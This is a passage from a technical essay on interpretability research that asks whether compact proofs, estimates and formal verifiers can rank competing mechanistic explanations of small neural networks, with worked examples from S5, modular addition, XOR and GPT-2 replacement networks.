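Their evidence covers many architectures and training settings. In networks with one hidden layer, replacing the neurons' input sums with fitted cosine waves preserved accuracy in most settings. When the modulus was 66, which does have useful cosets, networks tended to use the frequencies that match those cosets.

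McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. For p = 59, their formula shows that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the maximum logit. But the theorem assumes an ideal network whose logits follow the clock formula exactly, with no weak factor. They don't prove an accuracy bound for any trained network.

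Like the coset reading, approximate cosets would constrain the weights too little to be the basis for such a proof. Their definition allows runs of any length, even the whole group. The cosine model of a neuron that accompanies the definition is much more precise. In that model, the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, which matches the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues used.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise naturally. They examined the neurons' input sums for a single frequency in one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, where the sums formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, whereas a clock would give only the rim. Statistics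 from 703 trained networks showed the same similarity between the two designs.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock's representation can't occur, but their theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a cosine of a plus a cosine of b. A clock needs products of the two, so the assumption already excludes it. The measured discs are the stronger evidence, though they don't explain why the logits in Zhong and colleagues' tests depended clearly on a − b for the pizza network but not for the clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't prove an accuracy bound either.

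He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report doubled and evenly spread phases in ReLU networks with 512 neurons and p = 23 in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a separate paper from their work on group composition. They prove that a network with all frequencies present and perfectly balanced phases picks out the correct sum, because the neurons' individual errors cancel. The theorem again describes ideal weights. Turning it into a proof about a trained network would require bounding the distance between that network and the ideal one, as Wu and colleagues did for S5.

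Other recent work treats the question as closed or addresses a different one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the clock to multiplication, describes addition as "fully reverse-engineered". *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines why training produces these frequencies.

An experiment in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows why the distance matters. ReLU networks were trained on addition with many wrong labels, which kept them from learning to add correctly. Idealized models built from the phases in their weights were right 95.8% of the time, while the networks were right 0.40% of the time.

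## Can length and tightness rank explanations?

Nobody has proved bounds from both the clock and the pizza explanations. Even a proof from each might not show which explanation is better, because one proof could be shorter and the other could give a tighter bound.

### Shorter or tighter

Take three invented verifiers for an S5 network with perfect accuracy, for which brute force needs 221 million operations:

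| Verifier | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 million | 60% |
| B | 30 million | 90% |
| C | 40 million | 85% |

B beats C because it is both shorter and tighter. Neither A nor B beats the other, since A needs less than a quarter of the computation but B proves a bound 1.5 times as high. One verifier beats another if it is at least as short and at least as tight, and strictly better on at least one of the two. The verifiers that no other verifier beats form the *Pareto frontier*. Here they are A, B, brute force, which is the only one that proves 100%, and the program that always returns 0, which needs the least computation.

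Wu and colleagues write that a good explanation should push this frontier outward. That is a sensible test of whether a new explanation adds anything to what people could already prove, but it doesn't always show which of two explanations is better.

One explanation can also yield many proofs, each at a different point on the chart. Gross and colleagues built a hundred proof strategies from one explanation of the network that finds the largest number. Comparing two explanations therefore means comparing two frontiers, and these can cross, with one explanation better for short proofs and the other for long ones. Each known frontier includes only the verifiers people have thought of. On S5, the two frontiers have about one point each, and one team wrote both verifiers, putting more effort into the one for its own explanation.

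### Forcing a single score

A complete ranking requires deciding how much extra computation a tighter bound justifies. One way is to set a limit on the number of operations and compare the bounds within it. Only A fits a limit of 10 million operations, but B also fits a limit of 35 million and has the tighter bound, so the ranking depends on the limit.

Another way to rank the explanations is to count the operations needed to finish checking every input pair. The S5 verifiers record which pairs they have certified, so one could run the network on the rest. A third way is to divide each bound by the bound brute force could certify with the same number of operations.

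| Verifier | Operations to reach the exact accuracy | Bound ÷ brute-force bound for the same operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 40% of 221 = 95 million | 19 |
| B | 30 + 10% of 221 = 52 million | 6.6 |
| C | 40 + 15% of 221 = 73 million | 4.7 |

B wins on the first score and A on the second. The first score makes sense only if someone wants the exact accuracy and can run brute force on the leftover inputs. For lists of twenty numbers, where brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, checking the leftover inputs would take far more computation than everything else, and the ranking would depend on tightness alone. The second score favors very short proofs that establish very little. A verifier that proved an accuracy of 1% with 10,000 operations would score 221.

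The first score can also be applied to the S5 results. The ρ-set verifier takes 0.75 seconds and leaves 49.6% of the pairs uncertified on average. Checking the remaining pairs by brute force would bring the total to about 1.8 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force alone.

*Evaluating Explanations* contains a formula that looks like a ready-made exchange rate:

log(accuracy) − complexity.

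Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and complexity can be the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. The formula is meant to define when an explanation is *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

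For compact proofs, the units don't match, because a bound is a share of inputs and a length is a number of operations. One could score an explanation by log(bound) − λ · log(operations), but somebody has to choose λ. B's bound is 1.5 times A's and its length is 4.3 times A's, so B scores higher only if λ is below 0.28. Any explanation with a bound of 0% scores minus infinity, however much of the network it describes correctly.

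### What proof length measures

The advantage of the ρ-set verifier over brute force depends heavily on how one measures length. In the table, m is the number of neurons and n is the number of group elements.

| Measure | Brute force | ρ-set verifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with size | m · n³ | m · n² | 120 |
| Multiplications | 221 million | 7 million | 31 |
| Average time | 2.20 s | 0.75 s | 3 |

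The growth formula ignores constant factors, and the verifier does about four multiplications per neuron for each input pair. The gap between the two times, 31 and 3, is harder to explain. An ordinary processor can do 221 million multiplications in well under a second, so both times are probably mostly overhead. Brute force is also almost entirely matrix multiplication, which computers do unusually fast.

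Even the operation count depends on how the matrices are multiplied. Wu and colleagues assume the schoolbook method, but three rounds of Strassen's method would cut the number of multiplications in brute force by about a third.

The coset and ρ-set readings were ranked by their bounds alone, not by length. Wu and colleagues designed both verifiers so that their running time grows with m · n², and they report no time for the coset verifier.

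None of these measures includes the work of finding the reading. Part of that work is small. Once Wu and colleagues knew what to look for, a program could extract the ρ-set description from each new network. Matching every neuron's left weights to an irrep takes about 2 million multiplications, and sorting the vectors into clusters probably takes fewer. One could therefore build the search into the verifier. The verifier would then need no encoded reading and would return the same bounds with perhaps 10 million multiplications. The knowledge about ρ-sets would be in the program and in the pen-and-paper argument that the program is sound, and proof length counts neither.

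Proof length doesn't count the large amount of human work needed to discover that there are ρ-sets to look for. That is reasonable, since a theorem is no worse for having taken years to find. But it means that a short proof is evidence of regularity in the weights, which somebody could exploit without understanding it. A computer search might find a compressed description of the weights that makes a proof short but from which a mathematician learns nothing.

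Proof length also does little to penalize a reading for unnecessary detail. A verifier can skip whatever it doesn't need, so adding detail to a reading never makes the best available proof longer. Even if the verifier had to read everything, a description ten times as long as the list of the network's 46,200 weights would add less than 7% to a proof of 7 million operations.

This matters for the S5 contest because anyone with the ρ-set description can work out the coset reading's list of subgroups with little computation and run any coset verifier on it. So if both readings had their best possible proofs, the ρ-set reading could never do noticeably worse than the coset reading on a network whose vectors it describes correctly, and the only open question was how much better it would do.

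Gross and colleagues' count of unexplained dimensions doesn't fill this gap, because it takes the reading's claims to be true.

### What the bound is about

A ranking can also depend on which quantity the proof bounds. The ρ-set reading gave an excellent bound on accuracy and a useless one on loss for many of the same networks. One reading can even have the better bound on accuracy while another has the better bound on loss. Suppose reading X guarantees a margin of 0.5 on 95% of the S5 pairs, while reading Y guarantees a margin of 10 on 80% of them. On the remaining pairs, both guarantee only that the right answer scores at most 5 below the highest wrong one. X has the better bound on accuracy. But the formula that turns margins into upper bounds on loss gives an average of 4.6 for X and 2.0 for Y, so Y has the better bound on loss.

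Accuracy and loss measure only a network's outputs, but an explanation is supposed to describe what happens inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviorally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate results also match the network's, layer by layer.

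A compact proof can test either kind, depending on the verifier. The ρ-set verifier also checks the neurons' outputs, so a bound near 100% shows that the hidden layer does roughly what the reading describes. A verifier that took those outputs as given could reach the same 100% without testing whether the hidden layer does this, and the bound alone isn't enough to tell which kind of verifier produced it.

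Some readings differ in ways that no proof can distinguish. For example, one can describe the neuron whose left weights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 as detecting whether the product sends 5 to 1, or as comparing two vectors from a ρ-set. If both descriptions specify the same numbers for all its weights, they lead to the same idealized neuron and the same bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Whether these two descriptions are the same explanation depends on the criterion for treating explanations as identical.

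### Simplicity and other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, draws a broader list of criteria for choosing between explanations from four traditions in the philosophy of science. In the Bayesian tradition, good explanations make the data probable. The other three traditions go back to Thomas Kuhn, to David Deutsch, and to Carl Hempel's view that explanations should appeal to general laws. To be valid, an explanation of a network must make testable predictions and describe a chain of causes among things that really exist in the network. Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, to being hard to vary, and to *fruitfulness*, which means correctly predicting things nobody knew when the explanation was made.

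They compare four methods by these standards. Three of them produce explanations as well as judging them: grouping similar inputs into clusters, breaking a network's activity down into features, and isolating sub-networks called circuits. Compact proofs only judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, because precise explanations allow tighter bounds, and because a useful bound generally requires an account of the causal steps. (Jaburi has a stake in the method, having started the project on the group networks.)

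Simplicity is where the framework and the proofs fit together least well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures, and warn that different measures can rank explanations differently:

- *Parsimony* counts the things that an explanation says exist.
- *Conciseness* is the length of the explanation in bits.
- *Complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Unlike these, proof length measures how long a program runs, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a measure of simplicity. The brute-force verifier is a very short program, but it takes a very long time to run.

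For the S5 readings, the choice of measure matters. The encoded coset reading gives each neuron one of 156 subgroups and one of 120 group elements, which takes about 14 bits per neuron, or 1,800 bits in all. The ρ-set encoding gives each neuron three vectors. For a four-dimensional irrep that is 12 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the whole network needs about 25,000 bits. By this measure the coset reading is more than ten times simpler. However, a shorter encoding of the ρ-set reading would store the shared vectors once and have each neuron refer to two of them, which would remove most of the difference. Parsimony is no easier to apply, since a complete circuit could count as 25 detectors or as five vectors and a direction.

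Compact proofs do better at testing whether an explanation is hard to vary. The coset interpretation leaves a detector's weights largely unspecified, which lowers the accuracy bound unless the verifier looks up the actual weights.

A proof doesn't measure how fruitful an explanation is. The ρ-set reading's account of why networks favor the standard irrep was given only after that preference had been observed, so by the framework's standard it counts for less than a successful prediction would. If two readings gave equally short and tight proofs, a correct prediction about networks not yet trained would be a good reason to prefer the reading that led to it.

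### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives an idea of how many ties between explanations need breaking. Its main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a computer to go through all its sub-networks. Méloux and three colleagues searched for explanations in two directions.

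Working from the network to the algorithm, they found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each part's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 interpretations in total. Working from the algorithm to the network, they took two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could play the role of each gate. To test a match, they changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Most of the resulting 45,702 explanations are incompatible with one another.

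Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of the first kind. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also considered choosing the simplest explanation, but report that this didn't narrow the choice to one in their experiments.

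A compact proof would break some of these ties. A sub-network counts as perfect if it works with the rest of the network removed, but a proof covers the whole network, so it must show that the omitted parts can't make the answer wrong. Suppose two sub-networks each give the right answer with a margin of 1. If the omitted neurons can shift the output by at most 0.4 for the first and 1.5 for the second, only the first leads to a proof. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* similarly recommends that an explanation justify what it leaves out.

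The many interpretations of a single sub-network, however, attach different gates to the same neurons with the same weights. A verifier could calculate the output without using the gate labels, so the labels needn't affect the bound. A compact proof would also save hardly any computation, because XOR without noise has only four inputs, and running this network on all of them takes 72 multiplications. Comparing such interpretations would be a fairer test in a network with many more inputs, where a wrong set of labels might prevent a verifier from treating several inputs as one case.

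*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness of interventions. Switching off part of a network can show that the part matters, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the part does. Other parts can also make up for the loss, so the measured effect reflects the response of the whole network. The paper recommends using the exact operation a part is supposed to perform to predict, for example, which later values should change and which should stay the same.

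A compact proof avoids the problem of compensation because it doesn't alter the network. It also measures how much an explanation compresses the network. Wu and colleagues point out that interventions don't measure this, so they give no reason to prefer a simple explanation over a complicated one that passes the same tests.

### Checking an explanation step by step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) judge interpretations by a set of axioms. They borrow the idea from program analysis, where researchers replace a program with a simpler description that approximates what it does. The axioms require an interpretation to approximate the network *compositionally*, meaning that its steps must correspond to the network's parts and together give the right result. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a well-known earlier interpretation and to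 a transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether conditions such as "p is true or q is false" can all hold at once.

They check the axioms statistically, on samples of inputs, and consider them necessary but perhaps not sufficient for a good interpretation. Small mismatches can also add up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 10%. A compact proof has to cover every input and allow for the largest possible build-up of errors, so it is stricter but also much more likely to fail for a good interpretation.

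The axioms could fail to separate the representation and coset readings on S5. The representation reading includes an intermediate result, the matrix ρ(x ⋆ y), and a suitable change of coordinates recovers that matrix even from a hidden layer made of coset detectors. Both readings might therefore pass a step-by-step comparison, if the coset reading were first made precise enough to run. Compact proofs could separate them, since a verifier based on the representation reading would need roughly 30 million multiplications and one based on ρ-sets needs 7 million. But this would rank the readings by how much computation they save, while the dispute is about whether the neurons multiply matrices.

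### When are two explanations the same?

Some ties may not need breaking because the rival explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this definition, the coset and ρ-set readings aren't equivalent, even for the standard irrep. A complete ρ-set circuit for that irrep fits the coset reading, but a network fits only the coset reading if each coset detector and its sign-flipped partner have their own order of weights. For this irrep, the ρ-set reading is a more specific version of the coset reading. This follows from logic alone, without a proof about a trained network.

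Sun and Toneva also test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

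One test of this method used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count the numbers. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. A second test compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

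This test can't rank readings by itself, because it only compares networks. Sun and Toneva also note that equivalence depends on the level of detail. Under a description that includes every weight, almost no two networks share an interpretation, while a description that covers only inputs and outputs fits any network with the right behavior.

Researchers could hand-build one set of S5 networks that follows the ρ-set reading and another with scrambled coset detectors, then test which set the trained networks resemble. That might tell the two readings apart in the 45% of networks for which the ρ-set proofs establish almost nothing.

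## Can larger networks be judged this way?

The networks in these comparisons have at most one attention layer and one hidden layer. In a deeper network, small mismatches between an explanation and the weights pass through many more calculations, and a verifier must assume that they reinforce one another every time. This is already a problem in the networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers.

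### A small error that looks enormous

The attention scores in those networks come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a regular part, which takes little computation to use, and a remainder that looks like noise. Multiplying the four remainders gives a table of errors in the attention scores. The verifier needs the largest difference between two errors in the same row, because that is the most the noise can raise the score of one number in the list relative to another.

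In the network they studied most closely, the true value is 1.85. On the same scale, raising an attended number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the noise does little harm. (The network later divides all scores by √32, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 given earlier.) But finding the true value means multiplying the matrices out in full, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. The table shows what the verifier has to assume if it uses other methods:

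| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent steps in the attended number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply only some matrices, then add absolute values | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Add absolute values without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

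The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. Multiplying the four values assumes that each matrix in turn stretches the same vector as much as it can, which doesn't happen here. The last and crudest method measures each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its limit would allow the noise to outweigh 390 steps, but the numbers only go from 0 to 63.

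These limits affect the proved accuracy. When Gross and colleagues switched from multiplying some of the matrices to multiplying none, the bound for this network fell from 64% to 29%.

An invented example shows how the problem grows with depth. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons, and the noise in each layer is a matrix whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1. The errors going in are 0.01 or −0.01. Each error coming out is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.001. The terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √100 × 0.001 = 0.01. A verifier that ignores the signs has to allow for an error of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

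| Noise matrices | Typical error | Verifier's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 |

If the right answer leads by 3, the verifier can no longer certify it after three matrices, even though the lead is 300 times the typical error. With 10,000 neurons per layer, and entries scaled down to match, the limit would grow a hundredfold with each matrix instead of tenfold. Singular values would give a tighter limit, about 1.6 after four matrices, but finding them takes about as much work as multiplying the matrices.

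A network with ReLUs between its matrices is even harder to judge this way, because the ReLUs prevent the matrices from being multiplied into a single table in advance. The verifier can only confirm that the errors cancel by running the network on particular inputs, as brute force does. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up, in which case a better explanation of the network wouldn't help.

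### What this does to a ranking

Correct and false explanations of a deep network could both easily get a bound of 0%. The correct one might not even reach the Pareto frontier, since the program that always returns 0 proves the same bound with less computation. An explanation of only the last layer could get a better bound than a complete one, because the verifier would have to run all the earlier layers in full and only the last layer's errors would lower the bound.

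Failed proofs would also become less informative. In the earlier example with invented odds, a vacuous bound roughly halved the odds that the reading was correct. Suppose a correct reading of a deep network leads to a useful bound only one time in a hundred, instead of half the time, and a false reading almost never does. A vacuous bound would then multiply the odds by 0.99, leaving them almost unchanged.

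This problem was mostly absent from the S5 networks because they have a single hidden layer. In these networks, the worst-case assumption overstated random errors by a factor of about four.

### Removing the noise

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the network (train it a little further) to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he was advising projects that were trying this, but he gave no results. A proof about the fine-tuned network would help choose between explanations of the original only if someone showed that the two networks work in the same way.

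Some noise can't simply be removed, because it comes from parts of the network that are useful on other inputs. Gross suggests systematically reducing the interference from these parts. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, for example, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 0.03. But checking this for 10,000 directions takes about 50 million dot products. If the directions followed a known pattern, a general argument could put a bound on all the dot products at once. Computer scientists call replacing random choices with systematic ones *derandomization*. Gross said he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, but he presented this step as an idea, without a worked example in a trained network.

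### Writing proofs automatically

For larger networks, people would also need a way to produce proofs without months of work on each one. Gross was most excited about *crosscoders*, small networks that describe a larger network's activity at all layers together, using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. He thought their output was already close to a proof.

The proof would work as follows:

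1. Record which features are active, and how strongly, for every input in the dataset.
2. Use the crosscoder to translate these features directly into the network's last layer, and read off the accuracy they imply.
3. Translate the features into the first layer too, and measure how far the result is from the real input.
4. Limit how much that difference can grow on its way through the network.

The first step requires running the network on every input, but this counts as finding the proof, so it doesn't add to the proof's length. The fourth step would save nothing if the verifier had to repeat it for every input. Gross therefore wants to run each feature through the network separately and combine the results, which works only if the features don't interact in complicated ways. Small errors would also build up in the fourth step, so automating the proof wouldn't by itself make the bound tight.

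### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees for the typical case might replace those for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is developing estimates of this kind. Like a verifier, an estimator takes a network's weights and an explanation, but it returns a best guess instead of a lower bound. It treats two errors as uncorrelated unless the explanation gives a reason to expect a connection. For the invented noise matrices, it would correctly estimate the error as 0.01, however many matrices there were.

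The assumption can also be wrong. An ARC researcher gives an example from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). To estimate what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, one can start from a half and treat each number as an independent coin flip. Nobody has proved that the numbers behave this way, and the researcher warns that such an estimator could perform terribly. ARC hopes that whenever the assumption fails, there is a reason, which someone can add to the explanation.

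ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for these estimates: they should be at least as good as those obtained by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. This standard is demanding, because 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it follows from the structure of the network, without the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose that, without a useful explanation of the network, the default estimate of its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would change only to account for those 100 inputs, giving 100 divided by the number of possible inputs.

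ARC researchers, including Wilson Wu, who had led the work on the group networks, have met this standard for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the neurons' average values, the correlations between them and some measures of how far their distributions depart from a bell curve. Neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so the estimator can leave out most of the more complicated relationships.

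They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the main experiments use ReLU. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. Depth also limits these estimates, although they degrade less severely than worst-case bounds. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

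Trained networks are harder because training creates the relationships that the method leaves out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that an explanation could specify which of these relationships the estimator should track, and that a program could update the explanation at every training step. ARC describes this as its next and much more difficult goal.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how difficult. Its main examples read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest:

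| Weights | List length | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | estimate roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial explanation, no competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the network is always right. In the other two, it compares the numbers after multiplying them by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it is wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. Simple geometry then gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

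In the largest of the three, ARC found several neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest excluding one particular entry. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons have too many connections to follow, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC offers this network as a challenge to other researchers.

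The S5 networks have more than 100 times as many weights, yet Wu and Jaburi's team proved that nearly half of them are at least 95% accurate. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a network is too hard to judge this way. The S5 networks are easier because of a symmetry that lets one input pair stand for all 14,400.

If an estimate replaced the proof, a reading with small unexplained errors would no longer drop to 0%, so partly correct readings could get different scores. But an estimate can be too high as well as too low, so scoring it requires measuring the true accuracy. A false reading could also do well by luck or by stating the answer. ARC therefore scores an estimator on many related questions or on randomly altered copies of a network. Unlike sound verifiers, its estimators needn't check whether an explanation is true, because checking would multiply the computation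 by roughly the size of the network. The assumption about correlations could also determine which reading scores higher. If two readings treat different parts of the network as noise, the one whose noise happens to cancel will look better, whether or not it describes the mechanism correctly. ARC's explanations also needn't make sense to people and can be as large as the network, so the best one might not be a reading that any researcher would propose.

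ARC also scores explanations by *surprise accounting*, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the explanation's checks are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains afterwards. Because both parts are in the same unit, nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other, as they do with compact proofs. The smallest network's explanation comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. That number is hard to measure, and ARC says only that 40 bits is plausibly low enough.

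None of these ARC publications compares rival explanations of a network. ARC made two estimates for the 32-weight network using different approximate symmetries, but the estimates don't contradict each other. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and the chance that good explanations of neural networks are practical to find at below 50%.

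### Formal verifiers on larger models

Other researchers keep the worst-case guarantee but apply it much more narrowly. They use existing neural network verification programs, which can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a small region. Two papers from 2026 use these programs to check whether a simplified stand-in for a network behaves like the original.

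Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study *circuits* in image-recognition networks. A circuit here is a part of the network that is supposed to produce some behavior on its own, with all other parts held at fixed values. To test one, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs for every image within a small distance of the chosen ones. A second test keeps the image fixed and lets the other parts take any values they could have for images within that distance. Researchers usually test circuits on a sample of images, and Hadad and colleagues report that even tiny changes to those images can make circuits found this way fail.

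They also want circuits to be as small as possible, so their programs remove one component at a time and check whether the rest still passes. Such a search can stop too early. In their toy example, six components compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0,

where ⊕ is XOR, and the network combines all six with XOR to get x₂. The first three components together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But the first component is enough by itself. The second and fourth also give x₂ together, and neither works alone.

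A proof of perfect agreement is therefore no reason to prefer the first component to that pair, or the reverse. The only basis for choosing is the additional preference for small circuits. Even the smallest circuit shows only which parts are enough, not what algorithm they carry out. The coset and representation explanations could agree completely about which neurons matter and still describe different algorithms.

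*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to language models. Researchers often explain these models with *replacement networks*, which imitate one layer using features that people can label. The labels are useful only if the imitation is close. One kind of replacement network, the *sparse autoencoder*, reproduces a layer's activity. Another, the *transcoder*, reproduces the calculation the layer performs.

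Ladner and Althoff first reworded sentences, looking for the versions that changed the active features most. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after to 0.27 (1 would mean no change) in the worst layer. Rephrasing the whole sentence lowered it to 0.05. These changes don't come only from the replacement networks, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of the sentences after a single synonym swap.

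They then proved limits on how far a replacement network's output can be from the real layer's, for a whole region of activity around a given sentence. They also searched the region for the largest error they could find. The true worst case lies between the two figures, so comparing them can distinguish a poor replacement from a loose proof. In GPT-2, both figures rose in later layers, so the replacement does get worse there. A similar search would be useful for compact proofs of networks too large for brute force, where a bound of 0% doesn't show whether the network is inaccurate or the proof is loose.

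When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders to have a small provable error, the limit fell by about 90%. This retraining changes the explanation and leaves the model alone, unlike the fine-tuning that Gross described. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording.

Each of these proofs covers one layer. If a region of inputs is carried through the whole model, the errors again compound and the limits become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of the model separately, then checking that every possible output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. The regions they can verify are still too small, by a factor of about five for GPT-2's sixth layer.

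Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their soundness proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The soundness arguments for the group networks were not checked this way. Using Lean for compact proofs might have caught the mistakes in the published formulas for the coset margin and the integration error.

Both papers prove that a stand-in agrees with a network near chosen inputs. Neither proves how often the network is right over all inputs, and a stand-in can agree perfectly with a network that gives wrong answers. Hadad and colleagues compare ways of finding circuits, and Ladner and Althoff compare ways of training replacement networks, but neither paper tests rival explanations of the same mechanism. One could do so by giving two transcoders for the same layer to a verifier and comparing the limits on their errors, which would show which one imitates the layer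 more closely. But two conflicting sets of labels for the same transcoder would always get the same limit, like the gate labels in the XOR network.
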